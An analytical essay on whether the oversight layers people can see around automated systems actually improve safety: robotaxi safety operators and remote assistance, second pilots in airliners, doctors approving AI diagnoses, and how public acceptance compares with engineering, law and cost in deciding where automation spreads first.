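By August 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin seem to no longer carry monitors. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that a website that relies on volunteers had tracked 170 Tesla rides in 54 cars in the city over two weeks, and none had a monitor. Volunteers don't see every ride, however, and Engadget also notes that remote human drivers had been connected to some earlier rides that looked unsupervised.

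If Tesla's bookings in Austin held steady after the monitors left, while fares and waiting times stayed the same, then the monitors were not needed to keep customers. Tesla would have to publish its booking figures to settle this.

A person on board can also help passengers in ways that have little to do with supervising the machine. In a British survey described in Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*, 70.2 percent of adults said robotaxis must be fully accessible, with features such as wheelchair ramps. Borsci and colleagues found that people who cared more about accessibility were less keen on highly automated trains. A passenger who needs help to board may want an attendant for that reason alone, and could benefit more from a better ramp than from a safer car.

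### The staff that passengers don't see

Waymo still keeps people available to help its cars remotely. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines. When a car can't determine how to proceed, an agent can answer a question or suggest what to do, but the car still steers and brakes itself.

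Waymo's specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. Only this team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla gives its remote staff more control. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators* that they can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

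Waymo's figures work out to about 43 cars per agent. If an agent cost $25 an hour, like the attendant in the hypothetical taxi, remote assistance would cost about 58 cents an hour per car, or about 1 percent of the $60 the car earns. Some cars will be parked or charging, so the cost per working car would be higher, but still a small fraction of the cost of an attendant.

At that price, Waymo has good reason to keep remote assistance even if no passenger has ever heard of it. A car that can't get past a badly parked lorry earns nothing until someone helps it, and it may block an ambulance in the meantime. Passengers' preferences matter indirectly, because passengers would complain about being stuck. They reward the company for smooth trips without knowing how often a remote agent made them possible.

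Senator Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to answer. Without that number, passengers can't tell a car that needs help once a month from one that needs it on every trip, and can't prefer the company with better-staffed support.

More openness about remote staff might not make them popular. Borsci and colleagues cite French interviews in which people considering fully unattended trains worried that remote supervisors would be busy with several trains or unable to understand a situation from a distance. One agent for 43 cars might alarm those people. Yet Londoners' most common concern about autonomous passenger vehicles is how they would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations, named by 48% of 1,053 residents in a June 2026 survey published by the Greater London Authority.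 Remote assistance exists for many of those situations, though passengers rarely see it.

### Why did Aurora put an observer back in the front seat?

In spring 2025 the American self-driving truck company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. On some trips an observer sat in the back of the cab. Aurora's trucks didn't operate in bad weather at the time. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) explains that a truck that ran into bad weather would pull over by itself. The observer could then switch to manual driving and finish the trip.

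Within weeks the observer moved to the driver's seat. Trucking Dive reports that PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for a person there because of "certain prototype parts" in the vehicle. Aurora maintained that safety didn't require it and that the observer would not operate the truck, but agreed out of respect for a long-time partner.

None of the three terms in the rule fully explains this decision. The freight customers weren't riding in the truck and don't seem to have asked for an observer. Aurora had already launched without anyone in the driver's seat, so Texas law didn't require an observer. The company also denied that the observer would prevent accidents. Aurora risked losing its supplier's goodwill, so the rule needs another term for business partners, who may have reputations to protect and legal risks of their own.

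PACCAR may have been more worried than its request suggested. Axios describes a short seller's report suggesting that PACCAR and Aurora disagreed about when to launch. Short sellers profit when a company's shares fall, so this one had an interest in making trouble for Aurora. But in the launch photographs Aurora released, the logo of Peterbilt, PACCAR's truck brand, had been removed or covered.

Other drivers could see the observer more easily in the new seat, but there is no sign that they had asked for the change. The pressure came from one company, though a person in the front seat can look like a concession to public fear.

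### What would people in Toronto vote for, and what would they buy?

Waymo began testing in Toronto in October 2026 and plans to carry passengers there in 2028. A month after testing began, the polling company Liaison Strategies called 1,000 residents. Sixty-four percent supported tests with a human driver, while 36 percent supported paid rides without one and 51 percent opposed them (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*).

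The second question removed the human driver and also asked about a commercial service instead of a test. Some people may have objected to the commercial service, so the 28-point drop in support can't show how much they value a human driver. A question about tests without a driver would have separated the two effects.

When asked what should happen next, 35 percent of respondents wanted to continue testing with a driver and without public driverless rides, and 18 percent wanted to end testing. Thirty percent would try driverless rides in selected areas, and 11 percent chose an ongoing paid service. In total, 53 percent opposed public driverless rides for now, and 41 percent favoured at least a trial.

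Residents gave those answers as voters and bystanders. About 45 percent thought driverless cars would make the streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, and 19 percent thought the cars would make the streets safer. A pedestrian who expects more danger has a reason to want a driver in every Waymo, including the ones other people pay for.

Liaison also asked Torontonians which ride they would choose. If a Waymo and a car with a driver both cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 71 percent would take the car with a driver and 15 percent the Waymo. When the Waymo was $5 cheaper, 27 percent chose it and nearly 60 percent still wanted the driver. In a YouGov poll, 85 percent of British adults chose the human driver at the same price and convenience.

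A company could pay for that discount by removing the attendant. The hypothetical taxi earns $60 an hour from three $20 rides, so an attendant paid $25 an hour costs $8.33 a ride. Ignoring the difference between American and Canadian dollars, the company could cut the fare by $5 and still come out $3.33 ahead on each ride.

Discounting a driverless ride from $20 to $15 would raise the company's profit only if each additional ride costs less than $8.75 to provide. Out of every 100 people, 15 would pay $20, which brings in $300, and 27 would pay $15, which brings in $405. The company would earn an extra $105 but have to provide 12 more rides.

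The 71 percent who want a driver can't force Waymo to employ one by taking other taxis, as long as other riders keep its cars busy. They have more influence as voters. If Ontario's government listened to the 53 percent who oppose public driverless rides for now, it could keep a driver in every car, which would deny driverless rides to the minority willing to pay for them.

### Which layers do laws and unions keep?

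Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area shows how much the law can matter. Briefly's *Tesla Starts Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors In Austin* (2026) notes that when Tesla removed its first monitors in Austin, its Californian cars still had safety drivers behind the wheel. California requires a company to get permits before it can run cars without a driver, while Texas was much more permissive. People in the Bay Area were already riding in Waymos with nobody in the front seats, so local customers' preferences can't have been the reason Tesla kept its drivers.

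The law, pilots' unions and passengers who say they would hesitate to book all help keep a second pilot in airliners, and any one of these might be enough. Repealing the law could therefore change very little if more than 4 percent of passengers would leave the hypothetical airline if it flew with one pilot.

Cargo airlines also fly large jets with two pilots, although they have no passengers to reassure. The law is enough to keep the second pilot in the cockpit, whatever customers think.

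In medicine, the state of Utah, rather than patients, decided that a doctor must approve 250 of Doctronic's prescription renewals before the AI can send them out alone. Bracic and colleagues did find that patients value a clinician's presence.

Unions can keep workers in place by seeking a law or by making removal expensive through strikes and contracts. A strike can backfire, as it did for New York's lift operators, because it also shows employers how much they depend on the staff. The Paris metro operator reduced the conflict over automating line 1 by moving its drivers to other work.

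Passengers may not share a union's concerns about jobs. Respondents to the European train survey tended to disagree that driverless trains would add to unemployment among operators (a mean of 2.48 on a scale where 3 is neutral). Passengers and unions could therefore both want staff on board, but for different reasons. If a railway guaranteed every worker a new job, the union might be satisfied, but some passengers might still want someone on the train at night.

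Oversight that users can't see depends most heavily on the law or the company's own interest. Capitol Releases reports that Senator Markey plans a bill to set standards for where remote assistance staff work, what qualifications they need and how quickly they can communicate with a car. The bill would also require companies to report on the staff's work. If companies had to publish how often staff step in, passengers could start to consider remote assistance when choosing a robotaxi.

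## Do the forms of oversight that reassure users also make systems safer?

Many passengers want a second pilot or a safety operator on board, and many patients want a doctor to approve what software recommends. All three can catch mistakes, but how many they catch depends heavily on what their job involves. A pilot who is flying the plane tends to stay alert, while someone watching a car that almost never fails may not.

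### Flying with one pilot while the other sleeps

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned detailed research on the second pilot after manufacturers proposed extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone for up to two and a half hours during cruise while the other slept. European airlines already let a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies.

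Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew faced two emergencies that began with one pilot alone at the controls. In one, a passenger became steadily more ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The captain waited in a briefing room or coffee bar and came back about two minutes after the lone pilot called. The captain then had to sit for 15 minutes without helping, to imitate the grogginess of waking up.

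The lone pilots all completed the hydraulic checklist correctly, but some made other mistakes. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because a second alarm sounded. Another chose to divert to a closed airport, then spotted the error while explaining the plan to the captain. The researchers suggest that a lone pilot could get some of the same benefit by explaining the problem to a rubber duck. Three of the nine rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure at 8 or more out of 10, while one rated it close to zero.

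Most captains didn't sit still for the full 15 minutes. Five of the nine broke the rule in the medical emergency and six in the hydraulic failure, and several said that nobody would follow it on a real flight. Pilots also worried about waking a captain unnecessarily, which could lead them to wait too long before doing so.

In a separate Airbus A320 simulator experiment, described in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), 80 percent of crews experienced high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test the most dangerous few minutes, before that pilot has woken up and returned.

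The final report identifies several hazards that current cockpits do not solve:

- **Incapacitation.** In a simulation study from 1971, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No current sensor detects as many kinds of incapacitation as another pilot can. If a flight attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, the average delay would be about seven and a half minutes, and cargo planes usually have no flight attendants.
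- **Sleep inertia.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.
- **Lost cross-checking.** Software can check some predictable tasks, but a lone pilot has to check everything else without help.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average, which is less than the planned two and a half hours alone.

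EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated."

### Why this doesn't show that one pilot is unsafe

EASA's question puts the burden of proof on those who want to change the rules. A proposal can fail that test because it is dangerous or because there is too little evidence that it is safe. Here there was too little evidence because manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they are developing to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work.

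The A350 experiment was also too small to measure risk, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if all 18 simulated flights had ended safely, the 95 percent confidence limit on the crash rate in emergencies like these would still have been about one in six. The experiment had no comparison flights with both pilots at the controls throughout, so it can't show how many of the mistakes a full crew would have avoided. Two pilots don't catch every mistake either. Three crews left the engines' thrust reversers out of their landing distance calculation, which meant flying about an hour further to London with two failed hydraulic systems. The researchers couldn't tell whether those crews had left them out on purpose.

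Requiring proof that one pilot is enough is still sensible, because flying with two is already very safe and airlines would be giving it up mainly for convenience or money. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop better monitoring and warning systems and test them in cockpits with two pilots. Those tests would show whether the equipment can detect a drowsy or ill pilot, while a second pilot is still there in case it fails.

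### What do accidents in small jets show?

Some small jets can legally fly with one pilot or two, so their accident records seem to offer a direct test of whether a second pilot makes flights safer. According to Business Jet Traveler's *Are Two Pilots Safer Than One?* (2026), flights with two pilots usually have a lower accident rate, but for a few models the second pilot makes no difference.

Pilots who fly alone differ from those who fly in pairs. Owners often fly their own jets, and they have proportionally more accidents than salaried pilots who fly the same type of aircraft alone. An owner may need only a private licence, which has looser medical and training requirements than a commercial one.

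This difference could produce a large gap even if the second pilot did nothing. Suppose salaried pilots have one accident per 100,000 hours and owners have three, with or without a colleague. If salaried pilots make 90 percent of two-pilot flights but only 30 percent of solo flights, the rates come out as follows:

- Two pilots: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 accidents per 100,000 hours
- One pilot: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 accidents per 100,000 hours

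Flying alone would look twice as dangerous because of factors other than the number of pilots. A fair comparison would need similar pilots on similar flights. Some owners hire a safety pilot to sit beside them, but Business Jet Traveler notes that no statistics show whether this prevents accidents.

An American decision in September 2026 is even easier to misread. Since 1984 the FAA had allowed some pilots to fly older Cessna Citation jets alone, although the aircraft's certificates require two. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended these exemptions, partly because the jets had about twice the accident rate of similar models.

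That comparison can't show how much a second pilot helps, because both groups of jets had only one pilot. It may show that the older Citations are harder to fly alone, or that their pilots had worse training. The FAA found falsified records and improper tests, and it withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category. The FAA also calculated accidents per aircraft instead of per flight hour, as Ryan (2026) points out in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*. If the older jets flew twice as many hours, the two groups would have the same accident rate per hour.

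Business aviation groups have asked for the underlying data. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October the FAA was open to restoring solo flights with more training and changes to the aircraft.

### Tired pilots and their associations

In a survey of about 7,200 European airline pilots in August and September 2026, 76.8 percent reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, adds that 24.2 percent fly when they are too tired to be fit for duty and do not report it, and only 11.9 percent trust their airline's fatigue-reporting system.

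The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, commissioned the survey. EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) describes it as a voluntary online poll. Exhausted pilots had more reason than others to answer. Leff (2026), in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, notes that the question also counted pilots who had nodded their heads or fought to keep their eyes open. The share who fell asleep is therefore probably lower than 76.8 percent.

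Even so, fatigue is a good reason to have a second pilot. A lone pilot who dozed for 0.1 percent of the time would leave the cockpit unwatched for about nine seconds in two and a half hours. With two such pilots dozing off independently, that would fall to about a hundredth of a second. Pilots on the same night flight tend to get tired together, so the real benefit is smaller. But if the second pilot were asleep for a tenth of the time that the first was asleep, having both would still prevent 90 percent of the unwatched seconds.

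The European Cockpit Association argues against reduced crews under the slogan "One Means None", because if a lone pilot collapses or goes to the toilet, nobody is flying. Pilots' associations also argue that a colleague catches errors and shares the work when several things go wrong at once. The EASA research supports much of this. The associations' members also have jobs and pay at stake, and manufacturers have aircraft to sell. The project consulted both sides, and Ferraiuolo (2025) writes in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the topic was so sensitive that the researchers avoided LinkedIn and public conferences.

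Two pilots can still fail to check each other. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic while its captain was resting, and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots at the controls didn't realise that the plane had stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but could not work out what was happening before the plane hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The crash illustrates the danger of a captain arriving in the middle of an emergency, but two pilots were at the controls throughout, as passengers expect.

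### Why do people watch reliable machines badly?

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the rare times it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about one in six of these longer jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that. A safety operator has a similar job, except that hours or weeks can pass between the events that matter.

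The 2018 death in Tempe shows how this can go wrong. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Uber's test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous movements each time the classification changed. It had no way to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second before braking, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

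The safety operator was there to handle this kind of failure. She had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and she looked up about one second before the crash. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for doing too little about a predictable problem. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked its recordings of them. It had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

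Google saw the same problem before anyone died. In 2013 it let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on highways, and it filmed some of them napping or putting on makeup. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, later said this was why the company gave up on cars that hand control back to a driver.

But safety operators can prevent crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers about 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, mostly with trained operators in the cars. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and Waymo's simulations suggest they would have had another 29 if the operators hadn't taken over. On those figures, the operators prevented about 60 percent of the contacts that would otherwise have happened.

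The benefit of having an operator shrinks as the car improves, because there are fewer failures to catch and the operator pays less attention. The table uses invented catch rates and assumes that every uncaught failure causes a crash, that the cars average 25 miles an hour and that an operator costs $25 an hour.

| Miles between dangerous failures | Share the operator catches | Crashes prevented in 10 million miles | Wages per crash prevented |
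|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 900 | $11,000 |
| 100,000 | 70% | 70 | $143,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 5 | $2 million |

Paying $2 million to prevent a crash can be worthwhile if the crash would have killed someone, but most crashes are far less serious. At some point the company would save more lives by spending the money on better software or braking than on an operator. Passengers who want the operator to stay won't know when that point has come, because the car looks the same to them after a hundred uneventful trips as after one.

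### Does a doctor improve the AI's diagnosis?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI usually made the results worse. In one experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so AI is now more often the better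 of the two.

A doctor who reviews a diagnosis can correct the AI's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the doctor fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, the review improves accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × f > a × s

Suppose the doctor fixes 30 percent of the AI's mistakes:

| AI's accuracy alone | Share of right answers the doctor can spoil before the review does harm |
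|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 98% | 0.6% |

A doctor reviewing a very accurate AI therefore has to be right almost every time they disagree with it. This standard gives all mistakes equal weight. A doctor who often delays harmless prescriptions but occasionally stops a fatal one could be worth having even if their reviews lower overall accuracy.

Recent trials fit this pattern fairly well. Everett and colleagues tested 70 clinicians on difficult diagnoses in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75 percent, and those working with an AI scored 82 or 85 percent, depending on whether they gave their own opinion first. The AI alone scored 90 percent, though its lead over the assisted clinicians could have been due to chance. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025)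 found that 92 doctors made better treatment decisions with AI than without it, but no better than the AI made alone. Neither trial found evidence that adding a doctor improved on the AI's own performance.

Doctors can also fail to notice when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from an AI. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, although all of them had trained in using AI and could ignore its advice. A patient who is reassured by the doctor's signature would probably expect the doctor to catch more of those errors.

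These trials used written cases, and results can differ in real clinics. Bean and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of test scenarios, but members of the public who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent. People left out important details or misunderstood the answers. A doctor who knows what to ask may therefore help even if the AI would diagnose better than the doctor from a complete description.

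In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this system or to one in which AI sorted the images, so that most needed only one radiologist. In the final results, published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 under the usual system. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group clearly did not do much worse, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Replacing the second reader in most cases seems to have been safe, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen with none.

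### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who nominally supervises an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even if that person had little real control. This protects the technology and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

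After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminally charging Uber. They charged the safety operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. She is an imperfect example of Elish's idea, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber had her work alone, with little supervision, at a job people are known to do badly, and she was the only one who faced criminal charges.

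A doctor who approves hundreds of AI prescriptions a day might have only ten seconds for each one. That is too little time to check the patient's history properly, but the doctor's name is still on the prescription. An overseer has real control only with enough time, information and authority to say no. Without these, the doctor's signature can leave patients less safe than they think, and it may also weaken the company's incentive to fix the software.

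### What are people in the loop good for?

People are most valuable when something happens that the system wasn't designed to handle. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and destroyed all three hydraulic systems, which disabled the normal steering. With help from an instructor travelling as a passenger, the pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The plane crashed at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Experiments such as those Vaccaro and colleagues collected provide little evidence about cases like this, because events that happen once in millions of flights barely affect average accuracy.

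Rare events can also count against human pilots. Unlike a machine, a pilot can fall asleep or deliberately crash a plane, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. To judge fairly whether a second pilot makes flying safer, researchers would have to count the disasters that pilots cause as well as those they prevent. The prevented ones are much harder to count, because when a crew corrects a wrong setting, there is no accident to investigate and often no report.

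Accountability is another reason to involve people. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and can complain to a licensing board or sue. But a company can also be liable, and it usually has more money than a doctor and more power to prevent the next mistake. Accountability therefore requires a named person or company that can answer for the decision, but not always a doctor who reads every case.

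Human supervisors also help developers learn. Waymo's operators revealed 29 situations in which the car would probably have hit something, and the doctors in Utah found prescription renewals that needed more information. Once serious errors are rare, developers can learn much the same things at lower cost by reviewing a random sample of cases.

However, reviewers need to keep their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before they started using AI. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed. If the effect is real, a doctor who relies on AI every day could gradually become worse at checking it.

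Having the machine monitor the person often works better than the reverse. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where an AI warned clinicians when it detected a possible mistake. Clinicians with the AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with collision warnings and automatic braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. Software can keep monitoring for months without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and the person stays involved because they are doing the work.

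### Which layers can users see, and which ones help?

| Oversight layer | Can users see it? | Evidence that it improves safety |
|---|---|---|
| Second pilot | Usually assumed | Fairly good: catches errors and incapacitation, but nobody has cleanly measured the effect on accidents |
| Safety operator | Yes | Good while the car still fails often and the company supervises its operators, weaker as failures become rare |
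| Doctor's approval | Sometimes | Mixed: helps when the doctor knows something the AI doesn't, but can lower the accuracy of a better AI |
| Emergency stop | Yes | Little direct evidence |
| Remote assistance | Rarely | Unknown, since companies don't publish how often staff step in |
| Automatic braking and warnings | Rarely, until they act | Strong for common types of crash |
| Certification and inspection | Barely | Indirect: can keep unproven systems out of service, but depends on enforcement |
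| Incident reporting and monitoring | No | Indirect: reveals faults that developers can fix, if people report them |

The visibility of a form of oversight is a poor guide to how much safety it adds. A second pilot both reassures passengers and makes flying safer, so passengers who insist on one are probably right for now. A safety operator in a mature robotaxi may reassure passengers more than the evidence justifies, while automatic braking gets little credit for the crashes it prevents.

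Passengers can see how many pilots are in the cockpit, but their safety may depend on oversight they can't see, such as an examiner's check of a pilot's proficiency. In May 2025 a Citation flown by a single pilot crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, but the FAA found that the pilot had received an improper proficiency check six months earlier.

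## Does acceptance decide which uses are automated first?

If public acceptance sets the pace of autonomy, it should also affect which uses are automated first. Machines would take over first where no user is on board, and where people who dislike the machine can easily choose something else. They would also come early where human workers are scarce, because users would then compare the machine with a long wait or no service at all. They would reach countries where the public favours them before countries where it is sceptical.

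Engineering, law and cost predict much of the same order of automation as public acceptance does. A vehicle without passengers is often easier to license, and a shortage of workers raises the wages that automation saves. The most informative cases are therefore those where acceptance predicts a different order from the other three.

### Why did driverless taxis come before driverless trucks?

| Use | First regular service with nobody at the controls | Scale | Most likely reason for its place |
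|---|---|---|---|
| Mining trucks | 2008, Chile | About 2,000 trucks by 2024 | Closed sites and high labour costs |
| Delivery drones | 2016, Rwanda | One company passed a million deliveries in 2024 | Poor roads and early legal permission |
| Robotaxis | 2020, suburbs of Phoenix | More than 500,000 Waymo rides a week | Engineering, then permits and cost |
| Highway trucks | 2025, Texas | About 100,000 miles in the first six months | Engineering |

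Driverless trucks started hauling ore at the Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile in 2008, and the mining company Rio Tinto introduced them in Western Australia later that year. Nobody rides in them, and mining companies control who else uses the roads. Remote mines also have to fly drivers in and pay them well. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, at roughly 15 percent lower cost. Acceptance, engineering, law and cost all favoured mines, so their early start doesn't show which mattered most.

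Delivery drones fit the prediction about scarcity. The American company Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, when the alternative was often a slow drive over hilly roads. In the United States, the law held drones back for longer. Operators generally had to keep a drone in sight without special approval to do otherwise, and the FAA didn't propose general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight until August 2025. Some Americans objected to drones, but mainly as bystanders rather than as customers. Residents of College Station, Texas, complained about the noise of Amazon's deliveries, and the company closed its drone site there in 2025.

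The best test is to compare robotaxis with highway trucks. If acceptance decided the order, driverless trucks would have come first, because they have no passengers to reassure. But Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, and Aurora didn't start hauling freight without a driver until spring 2025. By October 2025, Aurora's trucks had driven about 100,000 miles without a driver, a distance Waymo's present fleet covers in roughly four hours.

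Texas had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, so the law there didn't cause the delay. Freight customers don't seem to have caused it either, since the truck's manufacturer was the one that asked Aurora to put an observer back in the front seat. Under the four-date rule, the L and A dates had probably arrived, which leaves T and C as possible causes of the delay.

Highway trucks are a harder engineering problem in at least one important way. The distance a vehicle needs to brake to a stop depends on its speed, *v*, and how hard it can brake, *a*:

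d = v² / 2a

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second) and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres. A loaded truck travelling at 65 miles an hour (29.1 metres per second) and braking at 4.5 metres per second squared needs about 94 metres. The truck's software therefore has to recognise a stopped car or a fallen tyre from much further away, including at night. When the software can't handle a situation, a taxi can pull over on a quiet street, but a truck that stops on a highway becomes a hazard.

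Companies did automate shorter and slower truck routes earlier. In 2021 Gatik began running small trucks for Walmart in Arkansas with nobody at the wheel, on a fixed route of about seven miles. Like Aurora's trucks, they carried no passengers, so passengers' fears can't explain why they started four years earlier.

Engineering and law also had a lot to do with the order in which American cities got driverless cars. Phoenix has wide streets, little rain and a state government that welcomed test cars, while Waymo didn't open in snowy Denver until 2026. Texas law stops cities from banning driverless vehicles.

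Cost is still a problem for robotaxis. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. But investors seem to be paying for Waymo to expand before C, the date when the service pays for itself. The four-date rule assumes that companies wait until C, but a company with rich backers can expand earlier.

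### Do robotaxis go where people feel safe in them?

Ipsos (2026) asked 23,722 adults in 31 countries whether they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car. On average, 36 percent said they would and 36 percent said they would not. In *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You*, VanNieuwkuyk reports that 66 percent would feel safe in Thailand, compared with 18 percent in France.

The scores below subtract the share who would feel unsafe from the share who would feel safe.

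| Country | Score | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | +58 | No large driverless service |
| Malaysia | +53 | No large driverless service |
| India | +47 | No large driverless service |
| China | +39 | Baidu alone provided about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025 |
| Japan | −4 | Waymo plans to enter |
| United States | −25 | Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week |
| Britain | −28 | Waymo plans to enter |
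| France | −37 | Waymo plans to enter |

China's and the United States' scores are 64 points apart, yet the two countries have the largest robotaxi industries. Ipsos names nine countries where companies are testing or running cars that need no driver under set conditions: China, South Korea, Singapore, Japan, the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Belgium. Their average score is −11, while the other 22 countries average +4. The comparison is rough because some of the 22, such as Germany, have also had tests, but it doesn't suggest that companies favour countries where people feel safe.

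Waymo's expansion plans don't match the survey results either. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, lists ten countries where the company is preparing to expand. In seven of the nine that were surveyed, people were more likely to feel unsafe than safe. A company can make money in a sceptical country if it needs only a small share of a city's residents as customers.

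Some of the gap between countries comes from who answered. The samples in Thailand, Malaysia, India and China were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, and such people tend to be keener on self-driving cars. The American, British and French samples were representative of adults under 75. VanNieuwkuyk also suggests that people in developing markets may expect AI to be safer than the transport they have now. That would be reasonable in Thailand, where the roads are far deadlier than Britain's.

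Wages predict where robotaxis operate better than attitudes do. Suppose a robotaxi costs $30,000 a year more to buy and support than an ordinary taxi and works 3,000 hours a year. It saves money only if a driver would cost more than $10 an hour. Drivers in San Francisco cost more than that and drivers in Bangkok usually cost much less, so the people most willing to ride in a robotaxi often live where it would save the least. Wages alone don't explain why robotaxis operate in China, where drivers also cost much less than in the United States. Cheaper cars and strong government support make up for the smaller savings on wages there.

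The Gulf states are harder to test because the survey didn't include any of them. The Chinese company WeRide has run a commercial driverless service with Uber in Abu Dhabi since November 2025. In 2016, Dubai set a target of making a quarter of all journeys driverless by 2030. Gulf governments can grant permits quickly and face little organised resistance. Most taxi drivers in the United Arab Emirates are foreign workers, who can't vote there or form a trade union.

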